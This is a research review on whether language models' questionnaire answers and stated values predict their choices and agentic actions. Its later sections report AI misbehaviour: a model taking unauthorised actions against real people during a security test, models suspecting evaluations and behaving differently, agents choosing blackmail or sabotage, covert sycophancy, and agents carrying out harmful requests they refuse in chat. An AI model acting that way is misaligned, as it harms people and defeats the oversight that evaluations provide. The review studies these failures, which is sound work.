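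Models' decisions changed when Yang and colleagues assigned them personas, unlike in most of the results in *The Personality Illusion*. The target score was 4 for high personas and 2 for low ones. A model that ignored its persona would miss these targets by at least 1 point on average, but the models' decisions missed by 0.32 to 0.92. Self-reports were closer to the targets than decisions were in 12 of the 14 models, though the difference was less than 0.02 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The written explanations may account for some of the change in decisions, because a model can sound like its persona while choosing the same number.

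The researchers also had models state their traits just before each decision, work out which ones the situation involved, and plan a consistent action. This reduced the average gap by 21 percent in 13 models. The method resembles the priming in the sycophancy task, since the model's self-description is in its context when it decides. It may help a model act in line with that self-description, but it doesn't make a questionnaire from an earlier conversation more informative.

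### Whether broad traits predict people any better

Defenders of questionnaires can cite Mischel's point that broad traits predict single acts only weakly in people too. This is a good objection to any conclusion drawn from 11 or 16 models, because samples that small would usually fail to reveal a correlation of 0.20. It also makes the average of 0.09 across 25 models less striking, although those questions were about specific habits and should have predicted behaviour better than questions about broad traits.

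The objection does not explain why the links between traits and behaviour in *The Personality Illusion* so often ran in the wrong direction. If the traits had correlated with behaviour at 0.20 in the direction seen in humans, roughly 84 percent of estimates from 27 runs would have had the right sign, as would nearly all of the significant ones. In the paper, 52 percent of the significant links did. A better defence is that the runs differed mostly by noise, so even a questionnaire that accurately described each model could have failed to predict behaviour.

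Most of the experiments don't rely on single acts either. The sycophancy score covers 52 dilemmas, and Contreras had a median of 37 human ratings for each model. If the self-reports described a strong general tendency, averaging should have revealed it. Song and colleagues also found that the same questionnaires and replies that showed little agreement in models were linked in people.

Questions about specific behaviours remain the most promising approach, but they need to be tested across many models, with the questionnaire kept out of the task's context. If the true correlation between answers and behaviour were 0.47, as it is for human intentions and behaviour, about 33 models would give an 80% chance of detecting it. For a correlation of 0.20, the same chance would require about 194 models. Contreras came closest to such a test with 25 models, which would give about a two-in-three chance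 of detecting a correlation of 0.47.

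## Stated values compared with choices in described dilemmas

A model that ranks honesty above loyalty in a questionnaire may still advise a user to lie for a friend. Experimenters look for such mismatches by asking a model to rank its values, then inferring a second ranking from the actions it picks in described situations where those values conflict. Researchers call the difference between the two rankings the *value-action gap*, or the gap between stated and revealed preferences. Because both rankings cover the same values, experimenters don't have to guess which trait they are measuring, as they would with a card game or a reference letter. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how they ask the questions.

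### Early measurements of the gap

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) built a test called ValueActionLens, which combines 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory. For each combination, they had a language model write one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. An action that expresses social power in health, for example, might be choosing the whole family's doctor and making sure everyone complies. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each value for each country and topic, and separately asked them to choose between the two actions.

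In the test by Shen and colleagues, models' stated values conflicted with their choices in only 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 cases. The reported alignment rates, from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, suggest much more conflict because they are F1 scores that ignore every case in which a model endorsed the value in both its statement and its choice, and the models endorsed most values. GPT-4o-mini's score is three times GPT-3.5-turbo's, but their conflict rates were similar, at 15 and 19 percent. The test also covers one value at a time, so it doesn't show which value a model would give up for another.

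Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific cases. The probability of following a given principle differed between the answers and the choices by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows fastest when a model's choices go against a principle that its answers favored with near certainty, averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

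Some of these differences aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 said that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five. It refused when swerving would kill two, but someone could accept one death for five lives and still reject two. Another general question was about whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, not about the model's own values. In the more revealing follow-up, the model chose the better-looking partner when playing a man called Peter and the higher earner when playing a woman called Kate with the same looks and income. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender.

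### Three thousand requests for advice

Huang and colleagues ran a larger comparison that included people. They collected 3,000 posts in which Reddit users described a problem, 600 each about careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. For every post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten actions, one for each Schwartz value. The researchers divided these twenty actions among five questions, so that the four options in each question represented four different values. The resulting 15,000 questions are called VALACT-15K.

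In one post, a separated parent complains that the other parent is taking their three-year-old to a new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options are to insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the child's enjoyment, or remind the ex-partner of family traditions.

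Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered these questions and the PVQ, with five wordings of each prompt. Huang and colleagues also recruited 55 people in the United States and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Each person completed the PVQ and a sample of about 107 Reddit questions. Every model and person therefore had two lists of ten numbers, one showing how highly they rated each value compared with their own average and the other showing how often they chose the action that represented it.

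The two lists correlated at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so the gap also appears in people. The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, whichever country the models came from, while correlations between two people's choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The average model and the average person correlated at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the choices.

Rewording the prompts changed the questionnaire scores more than the choice scores, with an average coefficient of variation of 9.3 percent for the questionnaire and 2.5 percent for the choices. This doesn't establish that dilemmas are a steadier measure, because the five questionnaire prompts differed in substance, while the five dilemma prompts were all close variants of a request for the best or most appropriate action. One questionnaire prompt referred to the model's reasoning patterns, for example, and another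 to its personal feelings. The choice scores also summarise thousands of answers, so changes to individual answers could cancel out.

When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to pick the action that best reflected it, the models averaged 88.7 percent correct. Accuracy fell slightly when the prompt told them to act as a person who holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 percent on average and 6.6 percent for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance, but the models may have been playing the role realistically, since even very ambitious people don't always take the most ambitious option.

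### What a correlation over ten values can show

A correlation over ten values uses only ten data points. If we treat the values as a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.79 for the models' correlation of 0.32, and from about −0.30 to 0.83 for the people's correlation of 0.41, so the data can't show whether models or people have the larger gap. Testing ten models instead of one adds little precision when their profiles are nearly identical.

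A single value can also produce much of the correlation. If nine values have unrelated positions on the two lists, but power is three standard deviations below the others on both, the correlation over all ten is 0.47. This is higher than either figure in the study, but it reflects only the respondent's dislike of power.

The human figure appears to compare the group's average questionnaire answers with its average choices. If so, it doesn't show whether people who rate tradition highest also choose traditional actions most often. Testing this would require comparing many respondents on one value at a time, and these models differ too little in their choices for that comparison to work.

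The near-perfect agreement between models also concerns only how often they chose each value in total, so it can hide disagreements about individual dilemmas. Two models could make opposite choices between benevolence and security in every dilemma and still have identical totals, if each chose benevolence half the time. The totals for people are also much noisier, because each person gave only 107 answers, while most models gave 75,000. In 107 answers, a person picks an average value about 11 times, and chance alone typically shifts that number by about 3. People probably do differ from each other more than models do, since chance is unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, but a fair comparison would give each model only 107 questions.

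### How the answer options shape the result

A model may choose an action because it is good advice, regardless of the value it represents. In the bouncy castle case, many advisers would suggest a meeting. If the actions written for benevolence are usually sensible and those written for power are usually domineering, almost everyone will appear to prefer benevolence. This would explain why the average model and the average person make such similar choices while neither group's choices match its questionnaire answers. The prompts encourage choosing good advice because they request the most appropriate action rather than the one the model would take. Two experts matched values to actions with 91.3 percent accuracy, so the labels are mostly right, but correctly labeled options can still differ in appeal. Having people rate how sensible each action is, and then comparing only options with similar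 ratings, would show whether the choices reflect values or just good advice.

Models may also prefer options that resemble their own writing. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, had open-weight models write a free-form answer to each of 5,144 situations, then choose between that answer and ready-made alternatives. They scored the choices from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model always picked its own answer in both orders of presentation. The median was 0.79, and all 17 model configurations with enough valid answers preferred their own. Their own answers may have addressed the situations better. In the Reddit study, four models showed no systematic preference between options by GPT-4o and options by Qwen-2.5, but the study had no human-written options for comparison.

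The number of options also affects which values people and models favour. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that when dilemmas about giving advice offered four actions instead of two, both people and models moved towards options that expressed wisdom and away from those that expressed respect. Models also moved away from freedom much more sharply than people did.

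*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared PVQ profiles with answers to dilemmas in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Benevolence and tradition became more important in the dilemmas for all ten models, and power and conformity became less important for nine. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from ideals to pragmatic priorities, but the dilemmas themselves, which GPT-4o wrote from 36 templates, could also have caused such a uniform shift. If the traditional side was easier to defend in those templates, every model would appear to become more traditional. GPT-4o also scored the answers, though its scores agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

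### When the model may decline to choose

Most of these experiments require the model to choose, even if it has no clear preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this requirement matters, using 24 models and 16 values such as privacy, truthfulness and care. For the stated ranking, the models compared the values in pairs. For the revealed ranking, they answered 3,000 dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, a collection written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model typically imagines itself as an AI system facing a risky decision. For example, reporting a lie might count as a win for truthfulness, and letting it stand to save a life might count as a win for care. The wins and losses are used to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

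When models had to choose in both the abstract value comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let models answer "equal" or "it depends" in the abstract comparisons, and excluded those answers from the ranking. The correlation rose for many models, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

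The rise makes sense, because forcing a model to rank two values it has no settled view about adds noise to the stated ranking. But the drop is weak evidence that stated values fail to guide choices, because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma. Their revealed rankings were based on the few dilemmas where they chose a side, and with so little data, even a model with firm priorities would get an erratic ranking.

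Neutral answers are often reasonable too, since whether privacy should give way to care depends on the case. The 24 models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 percent of the abstract comparisons. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their results because it was neutral on about 84 percent of the general questions. A gap calculated only from models that state firm preferences, or only from the questions on which they do, can't be generalised to other models or questions.

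### Asking about the same situation

Questionnaires like the PVQ differ from dilemmas in being abstract and in collecting ratings instead of choices. Chetvergov and colleagues separated these two differences by having models rate each action on its own and then choose between the same actions. The models typically chose the action they had rated higher in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. This tendency met all of the study's reliability criteria in 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data.

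The researchers also inferred a ranking of the ten Schwartz values from each kind of answer. These are the median correlations between the rankings:

| Answers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings of actions and choices between them | 0.73 |
| Choices and free written answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings of actions and free written answers | 0.43 |
| PVQ and free written answers | 0.04 |

The PVQ's near-zero correlation suggests that much of the value-action gap comes from asking about values in general and then testing them in particular situations. This fits the earlier finding that questions about a specific behaviour predict it better than broad traits do. However, the figures for free answers depend on the software that detects values in text. One program found no value in almost half of the answers, while another found several in nearly every one.

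Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it, although most effects were small. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders.

### Whether reasoning or reminders close the gap

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether a model follows its stated values more closely when it thinks them through before answering. The test used VALDI, a set of 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each situation, the model first stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten Schwartz values. It then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning, and another language model labelled the values in the advice.

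The table shows how closely the advice matched the stated values in the same 500 situations. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and random labels would score about 0.30.

| Model | Direct advice | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning slightly worsened the match in three models and slightly improved it in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure *pseudo-deliberation*, the appearance of principled reasoning without matching behaviour. As evidence, they report that GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. But a model can deliberate well and still show this pattern, for example by considering the thrill of quitting a job and then advising against quitting.

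The low scores also reflect how hard the task is. Two paragraphs of advice can hardly express a position on ten values, and the scoring treats any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral. The labelling model's labels matched human labels reasonably well but far from perfectly, with a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Rewriting the finished advice to match GPT-4o's stated values worked better than correcting its reasoning. Over two rounds, rewriting raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577, while correcting the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. Some of the larger gain may come from tailoring the advice to the scorer, because the rewriting system detected values the same way the scorer did. But in blind comparisons, people also judged the rewritten advice closer to the stated values in 65 percent of the cases where they had a preference.

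Reasoning gave better results in a different test. In Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), language models chose between options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of new ones, so the choices followed a pattern. The language models named the attribute that the statistical model identified as decisive only 61 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches must be errors by the statistical model, which mispredicted about a fifth of the new choices.

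With reasoning turned on, this match improved for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B on all three topics. It worsened for Ministral-3-14B, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model. Naming the main reason for a choice is a narrower task than expressing ten values in a piece of advice, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they give no reason to expect that reasoning will generally close or widen the gap.

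Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt and told it to favor the higher-ranked value in every conflict. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. Simpler instructions work well. When Zhang and colleagues told models to argue from one side of a dilemma or the other, the values the models expressed shifted in the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a ranking in the prompt improved the match by about 23 percent with three values but only 4 percent with six. A long list of priorities therefore seems much harder for a model to apply than a single priority.

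### Choices without consequences

The main objection to this design is that choosing an action in a described case is still only a verbal answer. Economists infer revealed preferences from what people buy or give up, but a model that picks option B gives up nothing, and its choice affects no one. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) acknowledges that studies of this kind assume a model's choices in dilemmas reveal its values. The studies directly measure only a gap between general answers and specific ones.

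The objection is weaker for advice. When a user asks a chat assistant how to deal with an ex-partner, the reply is itself the assistant's behavior, and the user may act on it. The free-text advice in VALDI is close to this ordinary use. A multiple-choice question about the same problem is less so, because users rarely list four options and ask the assistant to pick one.

The concern that choices in written dilemmas may not predict behaviour is much stronger for dilemmas in which the model imagines running a clinical trial. The prompt describes the conflict and offers only two actions, whereas an agent with real tools would have to notice the conflict during routine work, think of possible actions and carry one out. A model could choose the honest option in every written dilemma and still miss a conflict that nobody had pointed out. Stated values may poorly predict even simple decisions. Didenko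 and colleagues note that Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between models' values and their behaviour in a donation task.

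## Agents that act with tools

A language model becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to a *scaffold*, software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The scaffold might show the model a folder of emails, run the code it writes and return the results. An agent can do harm directly, while a chat assistant usually does harm only when a person follows its advice. A questionnaire would be an easy way to predict how an agent will behave, but only if a model's answers reliably indicate how it acts when it has tools.

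### What a questionnaire has to assume

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind inferring an agent's behaviour from a model's answers. The first is that the answers carry over to the model's behaviour inside a scaffold, and the second is that this behaviour carries over across the wide range of real situations. The criticism applies to personality tests and to any other test that infers a broad tendency, such as safety, from a model's responses to short descriptions. This includes AIRiskDilemmas, the collection that Mahajan and colleagues used to infer models' values.

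They illustrate the problem with an invented model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model is told that the company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it will. In the agent version, the model receives raw workplace data: colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, chat about a rival's agent, instructions for updating models, and a cheerful email announcing that an upgrade arrives tomorrow. Nothing in the data suggests copying anything.

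The two versions differ in their inputs and outputs. The questionnaire states the relevant facts and draws attention to the moral choice, while the agent would have to work out for itself that the upgrade replaces the model it runs on. The questionnaire allows only a yes or no answer, but the agent would have to think of copying itself and then do it through small steps, such as opening a folder and moving a file, each of which may look harmless.

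*Interaction* matters because an agent sees the result of each step before it takes the next. If a copy command fails, the agent might give up, try another route or ask a colleague for help, and a single answer can't show which it would do. The scaffold also affects the model's *internal processing* because it may prompt the model to plan, break the job into parts and save notes, so the agent's actions can depend on what it wrote days earlier.

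Some of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's evidence concerns ability rather than conduct. They cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues in which a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7 percent to as much as 74 percent. But an agent can get better at puzzles without becoming more or less honest. Other evidence bears more directly on conduct. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that agents often carried out harmful requests that the same models usually refused in chat. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard chat training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

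These results still leave open whether a questionnaire can rank models. Even if every model refuses less often as an agent than in chat, the one that refuses most in chat may also refuse most as an agent. This rank-order stability would be enough for a company choosing between models, but not for one deciding whether an agent is safe enough, which requires knowing the agent's actual rate of misconduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question empirically open.

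Experimenters could test which difference matters by changing one at a time. They could embed the retirement dilemma in workplace data but keep the yes-or-no question, then remove the question, then let the model act over many steps. They would also need to test several scaffolds, because outside developers can put a released model into scaffolds its maker has never seen.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

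Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to studying action by having models start the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In each trial, a model saw two tasks, named one on the first line of its reply and began work on it. One set of tasks contained questions, most of them from Quora. Another came from GDPval, a collection of realistic jobs from 44 occupations.

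All 20 models tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was about 0.79. For rankings of economic sectors, such as real estate and health care, it was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed no agreement. Models that seem interchangeable when they answer questions may therefore differ more in the work they prefer.

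Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose the questions. One of the ten types was "leisure" questions, which they designed to elicit the kind of text that models produce when free to write anything, and nearly every model ranked this type first. If two models did so and ordered the other nine types at random, their rankings would still correlate at 0.27 on average. None of the occupational tasks was a favourite of nearly every model.

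More capable models made more coherent choices among questions, with fewer *cycles*, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. The trend was similar for occupational tasks, but among the 13 models without a strong habit of picking the first or second option, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because cyclical choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for describing how a model chooses. But a tendency to pick the first option is a response bias, so its disappearance in stronger models doesn't show that they have firmer preferences about work.

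The experiment also found that models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a tendency Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call covert sycophancy. The size of the effect implies that a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise similar one would pick it only about 14 percent of the time. A values questionnaire could easily miss this tendency, because a model could rate honesty highly and still behave this way. However, a chat assistant usually can't choose which question it gets, so the result doesn't show that it would avoid telling the truth when someone asks for it.

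**Free time.** In a separate experiment, the same models could do whatever they liked. When they could only write, their work was very similar. A language model labelled 84 percent of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. When they had a web browser and could run code, they did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some of the differences reflect skill, since weaker models often became confused by the tools and stopped early. But skill doesn't easily explain the contrast between the strongest models, which nobody could have predicted from their essays.

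These experiments cut off each occupational task after 300 tokens, so the results show which job a model chose and how it began, but not how carefully it would have worked. The models also did not rank the same tasks without doing them, so the results don't show whether having to do the work changes the choice.

### Stated priorities and actual decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared stated and revealed priorities directly, using medical decisions. A model read a patient's details and estimated the probability, p, that the patient had a disease. Separately, it chose to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The expected costs of these options are

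diagnose = (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − p)

rule out = (cost of a missed disease) × p

defer = cost of deferring

A model that acts on consistent priorities will usually choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Yamin and colleagues could therefore use many decisions to infer the costs that best explained them. They also asked each model what costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients.

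Suppose a model's decisions imply penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 0.5 for deferring and 5 for a missed disease. For a patient with a 5 percent chance of disease, ruling it out has an expected penalty of 0.25, so it is the best option. If the model reports a penalty of 20 for a missed disease, the expected penalty for ruling it out would be 1.0, and the self-report wrongly implies that the model will defer. The models often made this kind of error, rating a missed disease as worse relative to a false alarm than their decisions implied.

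The table shows how often the model's decision matched the one that each set of costs predicted. Predicting at random would give 33 percent.

| Model | General self-report | Self-report for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

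The comparison favors the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they then used them to predict. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which a low cost of deferring can describe without revealing any subtle priorities. For Llama 4 Scout, the inferred costs did hardly any better than its self-report for the patient. The self-reports' poor results are still informative. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, predictions based on its self-report matched its decisions less often than random predictions would have.

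Priorities inferred from decisions also depend on context. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability of disease to the prompt, the models became more decisive, as if they had become more averse to deferring. Their decisions then matched the priorities inferred under the new prompt in 85 to 100 percent of cases. A model's priorities can therefore be consistent within each prompt but differ between prompts. None of these decisions involved tools, so self-reports can fail even without a scaffold.

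Economic games show a similar mismatch. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to estimate how much they cared about things such as their own payoff, their partner's payoff and the environment. It then used these estimates to predict the outcomes of each game's final round, when there are no future moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner and the environment varied with the game and the model.

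**Preferences as incentives.** In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and ranked the outcomes based on its choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 percent of new choices, so the stated preferences were very coherent.

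The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three language models compared the entries but were not shown which outcome was at stake. Entries written for an outcome near the top of the model's ranking won 51.2 percent of the time against entries written for one near the bottom (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent).

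The models could have written better entries. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort, the entries won 76.8 percent of comparisons. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a 61.2 percent win rate. Entries written after a promise to fund a harmful cause won 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no sponsor.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings. But an assistant that works equally hard for every cause is behaving well, and post-training may have taught it to do this. The preference might still matter when the model has to divide resources. Zhou and Ackerman note that Slama and colleagues found this pattern. In that study, models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they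 performed tasks. Stated preferences may predict some kinds of action and not others.

### The story around the task

An agent's behaviour can also depend on the kind of job it appears to be doing. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), Wang, Lester and Srivastava built three text games with the same structure but different stories. The agent was a student investigating a disease outbreak, an engineer tracing a computer fault or a detective solving a diamond theft. Each game had four stages and six locations, and the agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move between locations.

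Wang, Lester and Srivastava gave Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B ten personas, such as someone who prefers learning through conversation, and ran 1,890 sessions, each set in a story. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models read most in the computer story, talked most in the disease story and tested most in the detective story. They attribute this pattern to pretraining, since text about medicine contains many consultations and text about crime contains many forensic tests.

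These habits did not look like sensible adaptation. Agents that read more in the computer story succeeded more often. But in two of the three models, agents that talked more in the disease story or tested more in the detective story succeeded less often. The correlations don't prove that the habits caused the failures, because an agent that is already stuck may keep asking people for help.

The exact size of the story's effect also depends on the experiment's design. Each game had 12 to 15 documents, and the agent could use each one only once per stage, so some games allowed slightly more reading than others. The personas described learning styles but contained no direct instructions, and an instruction to read everything before talking would presumably have narrowed the gap.

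Personas still had large effects within a story. In the disease game with Llama, success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the persona. A developer who tested a persona in only one story would conclude that it worked, but the same agent might behave differently in another job.

To measure what carried over, the researchers compared each persona with the average for its story, much as Mischel and Shoda compared each child with the norm for the situation. They then correlated each persona's differences from the average across stories. The average correlation was 0.44 for the conversational persona and −0.13 for one that favoured high-level thinking. "Conversation" corresponds to an action available in every game, whereas "high-level thinking" could mean many things. When Wang, Lester and Srivastava replaced the concrete words in one stable persona with abstract ones, its consistency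 across stories fell by 95 percent.

An agent's name can affect how it behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage research. The model sabotaged the research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treats such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in that story would be likely to behave.

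Self-reports show a related gap. Models trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained in a released model, Claude Opus 4.5. A questionnaire that addresses the model as Claude may therefore give inaccurate results for an agent that a company deploys under a different name.

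### Knowing that an action is harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. During one of its security tests in July 2026, models took unauthorised actions against real people who had no part in the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had turned off some of the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases.

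In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test and separately asked Claude Mythos 5 about them. The model often took actions that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, but the problem was most prominent in Claude Mythos 5.

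This result is strong evidence against tests that only have a model judge whether an action is wrong, because a model can judge the action correctly and still take it while pursuing a goal. The result is less informative about self-prediction. Judging that an action would harm people is different from predicting that one would refrain from it, and the model might have predicted its own behavior correctly if asked.

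**Suspecting a test.** While acting, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. If a model misbehaves only because it thinks nobody is real, the result might overstate how dangerous it is in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the misconduct as important evidence. The model's reasons for believing in a simulation were invalid, and in the original incident the people were real. An agent that convinces itself of this on invalid grounds is dangerous whether it sincerely holds the belief or uses it as an excuse.

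The opposite error is also possible, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, as Salecha and colleagues suspected with personality questionnaires. Tests with tools can look more like real work, but models sometimes identify these as possible tests too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which agents had opportunities for misconduct. In one simulation, 12 of 20 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro included a statement that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 5 of 20 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and no more than 2 for models from other companies.

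A model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one, so these counts are a minimum. A choice between two harmless tasks should be less vulnerable to this problem, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue, because neither option is obviously right. Questionnaires about honesty or cruelty are much more vulnerable, because the admirable answer is usually obvious.

A single run is a poor guide to how a model behaves, even when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 refused a request in one run but carried it out in another of the same scenario. The failure rates in their study shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because they deliberately searched for scenarios in which models would fail.

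### Training on talk and predicting action

A model's words and its conduct as an agent are not independent. Kutasov and colleagues changed how agents behaved by training them on chat. They tested the agents in fictional scenarios that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmail or sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of cases before the extra training. The rates afterwards depended on the training examples:

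| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that avoid misconduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. These examples resemble the test much less than the others do, yet they worked as well as the largest set with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall misconduct score on a broader automated audit.

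Claude had rewritten each piece of ethical advice to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct fell only to 19 percent. They believe the better examples worked by teaching the model why an action is wrong, but say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

The problem that prompted this research supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young. Nearly all the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behaviour used chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues report that this was enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. In a later experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training conversations but kept the users' requests the same. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agentic tests improved faster. The context in training conversations therefore affects whether good behaviour carries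 over, even if the task stays the same.

The advice training's results may be unusually good, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples and highlighted the ones that worked best. One set, which they filtered with a model that scores answers during Claude's post-training, did even worse than the set that left misconduct at 15 percent.

The advice training shows that a developer can change an agent's actions by changing how the model talks about ethics. It is not evidence that questionnaires work, because a questionnaire is useful if it can be used to predict which of several existing models will behave better. Advice training could improve every model's conduct and still leave large differences in conduct between models that all give excellent advice.

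Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that a model's answers about values predict how it acts as an agent. They trained versions of a model on different amounts and mixtures of documents about the constitution. Versions that gave better answers to open-ended questions about values also tended to do better on the blackmail test. This is a closer link between what models say and how they act as agents than most of the questionnaire studies found.

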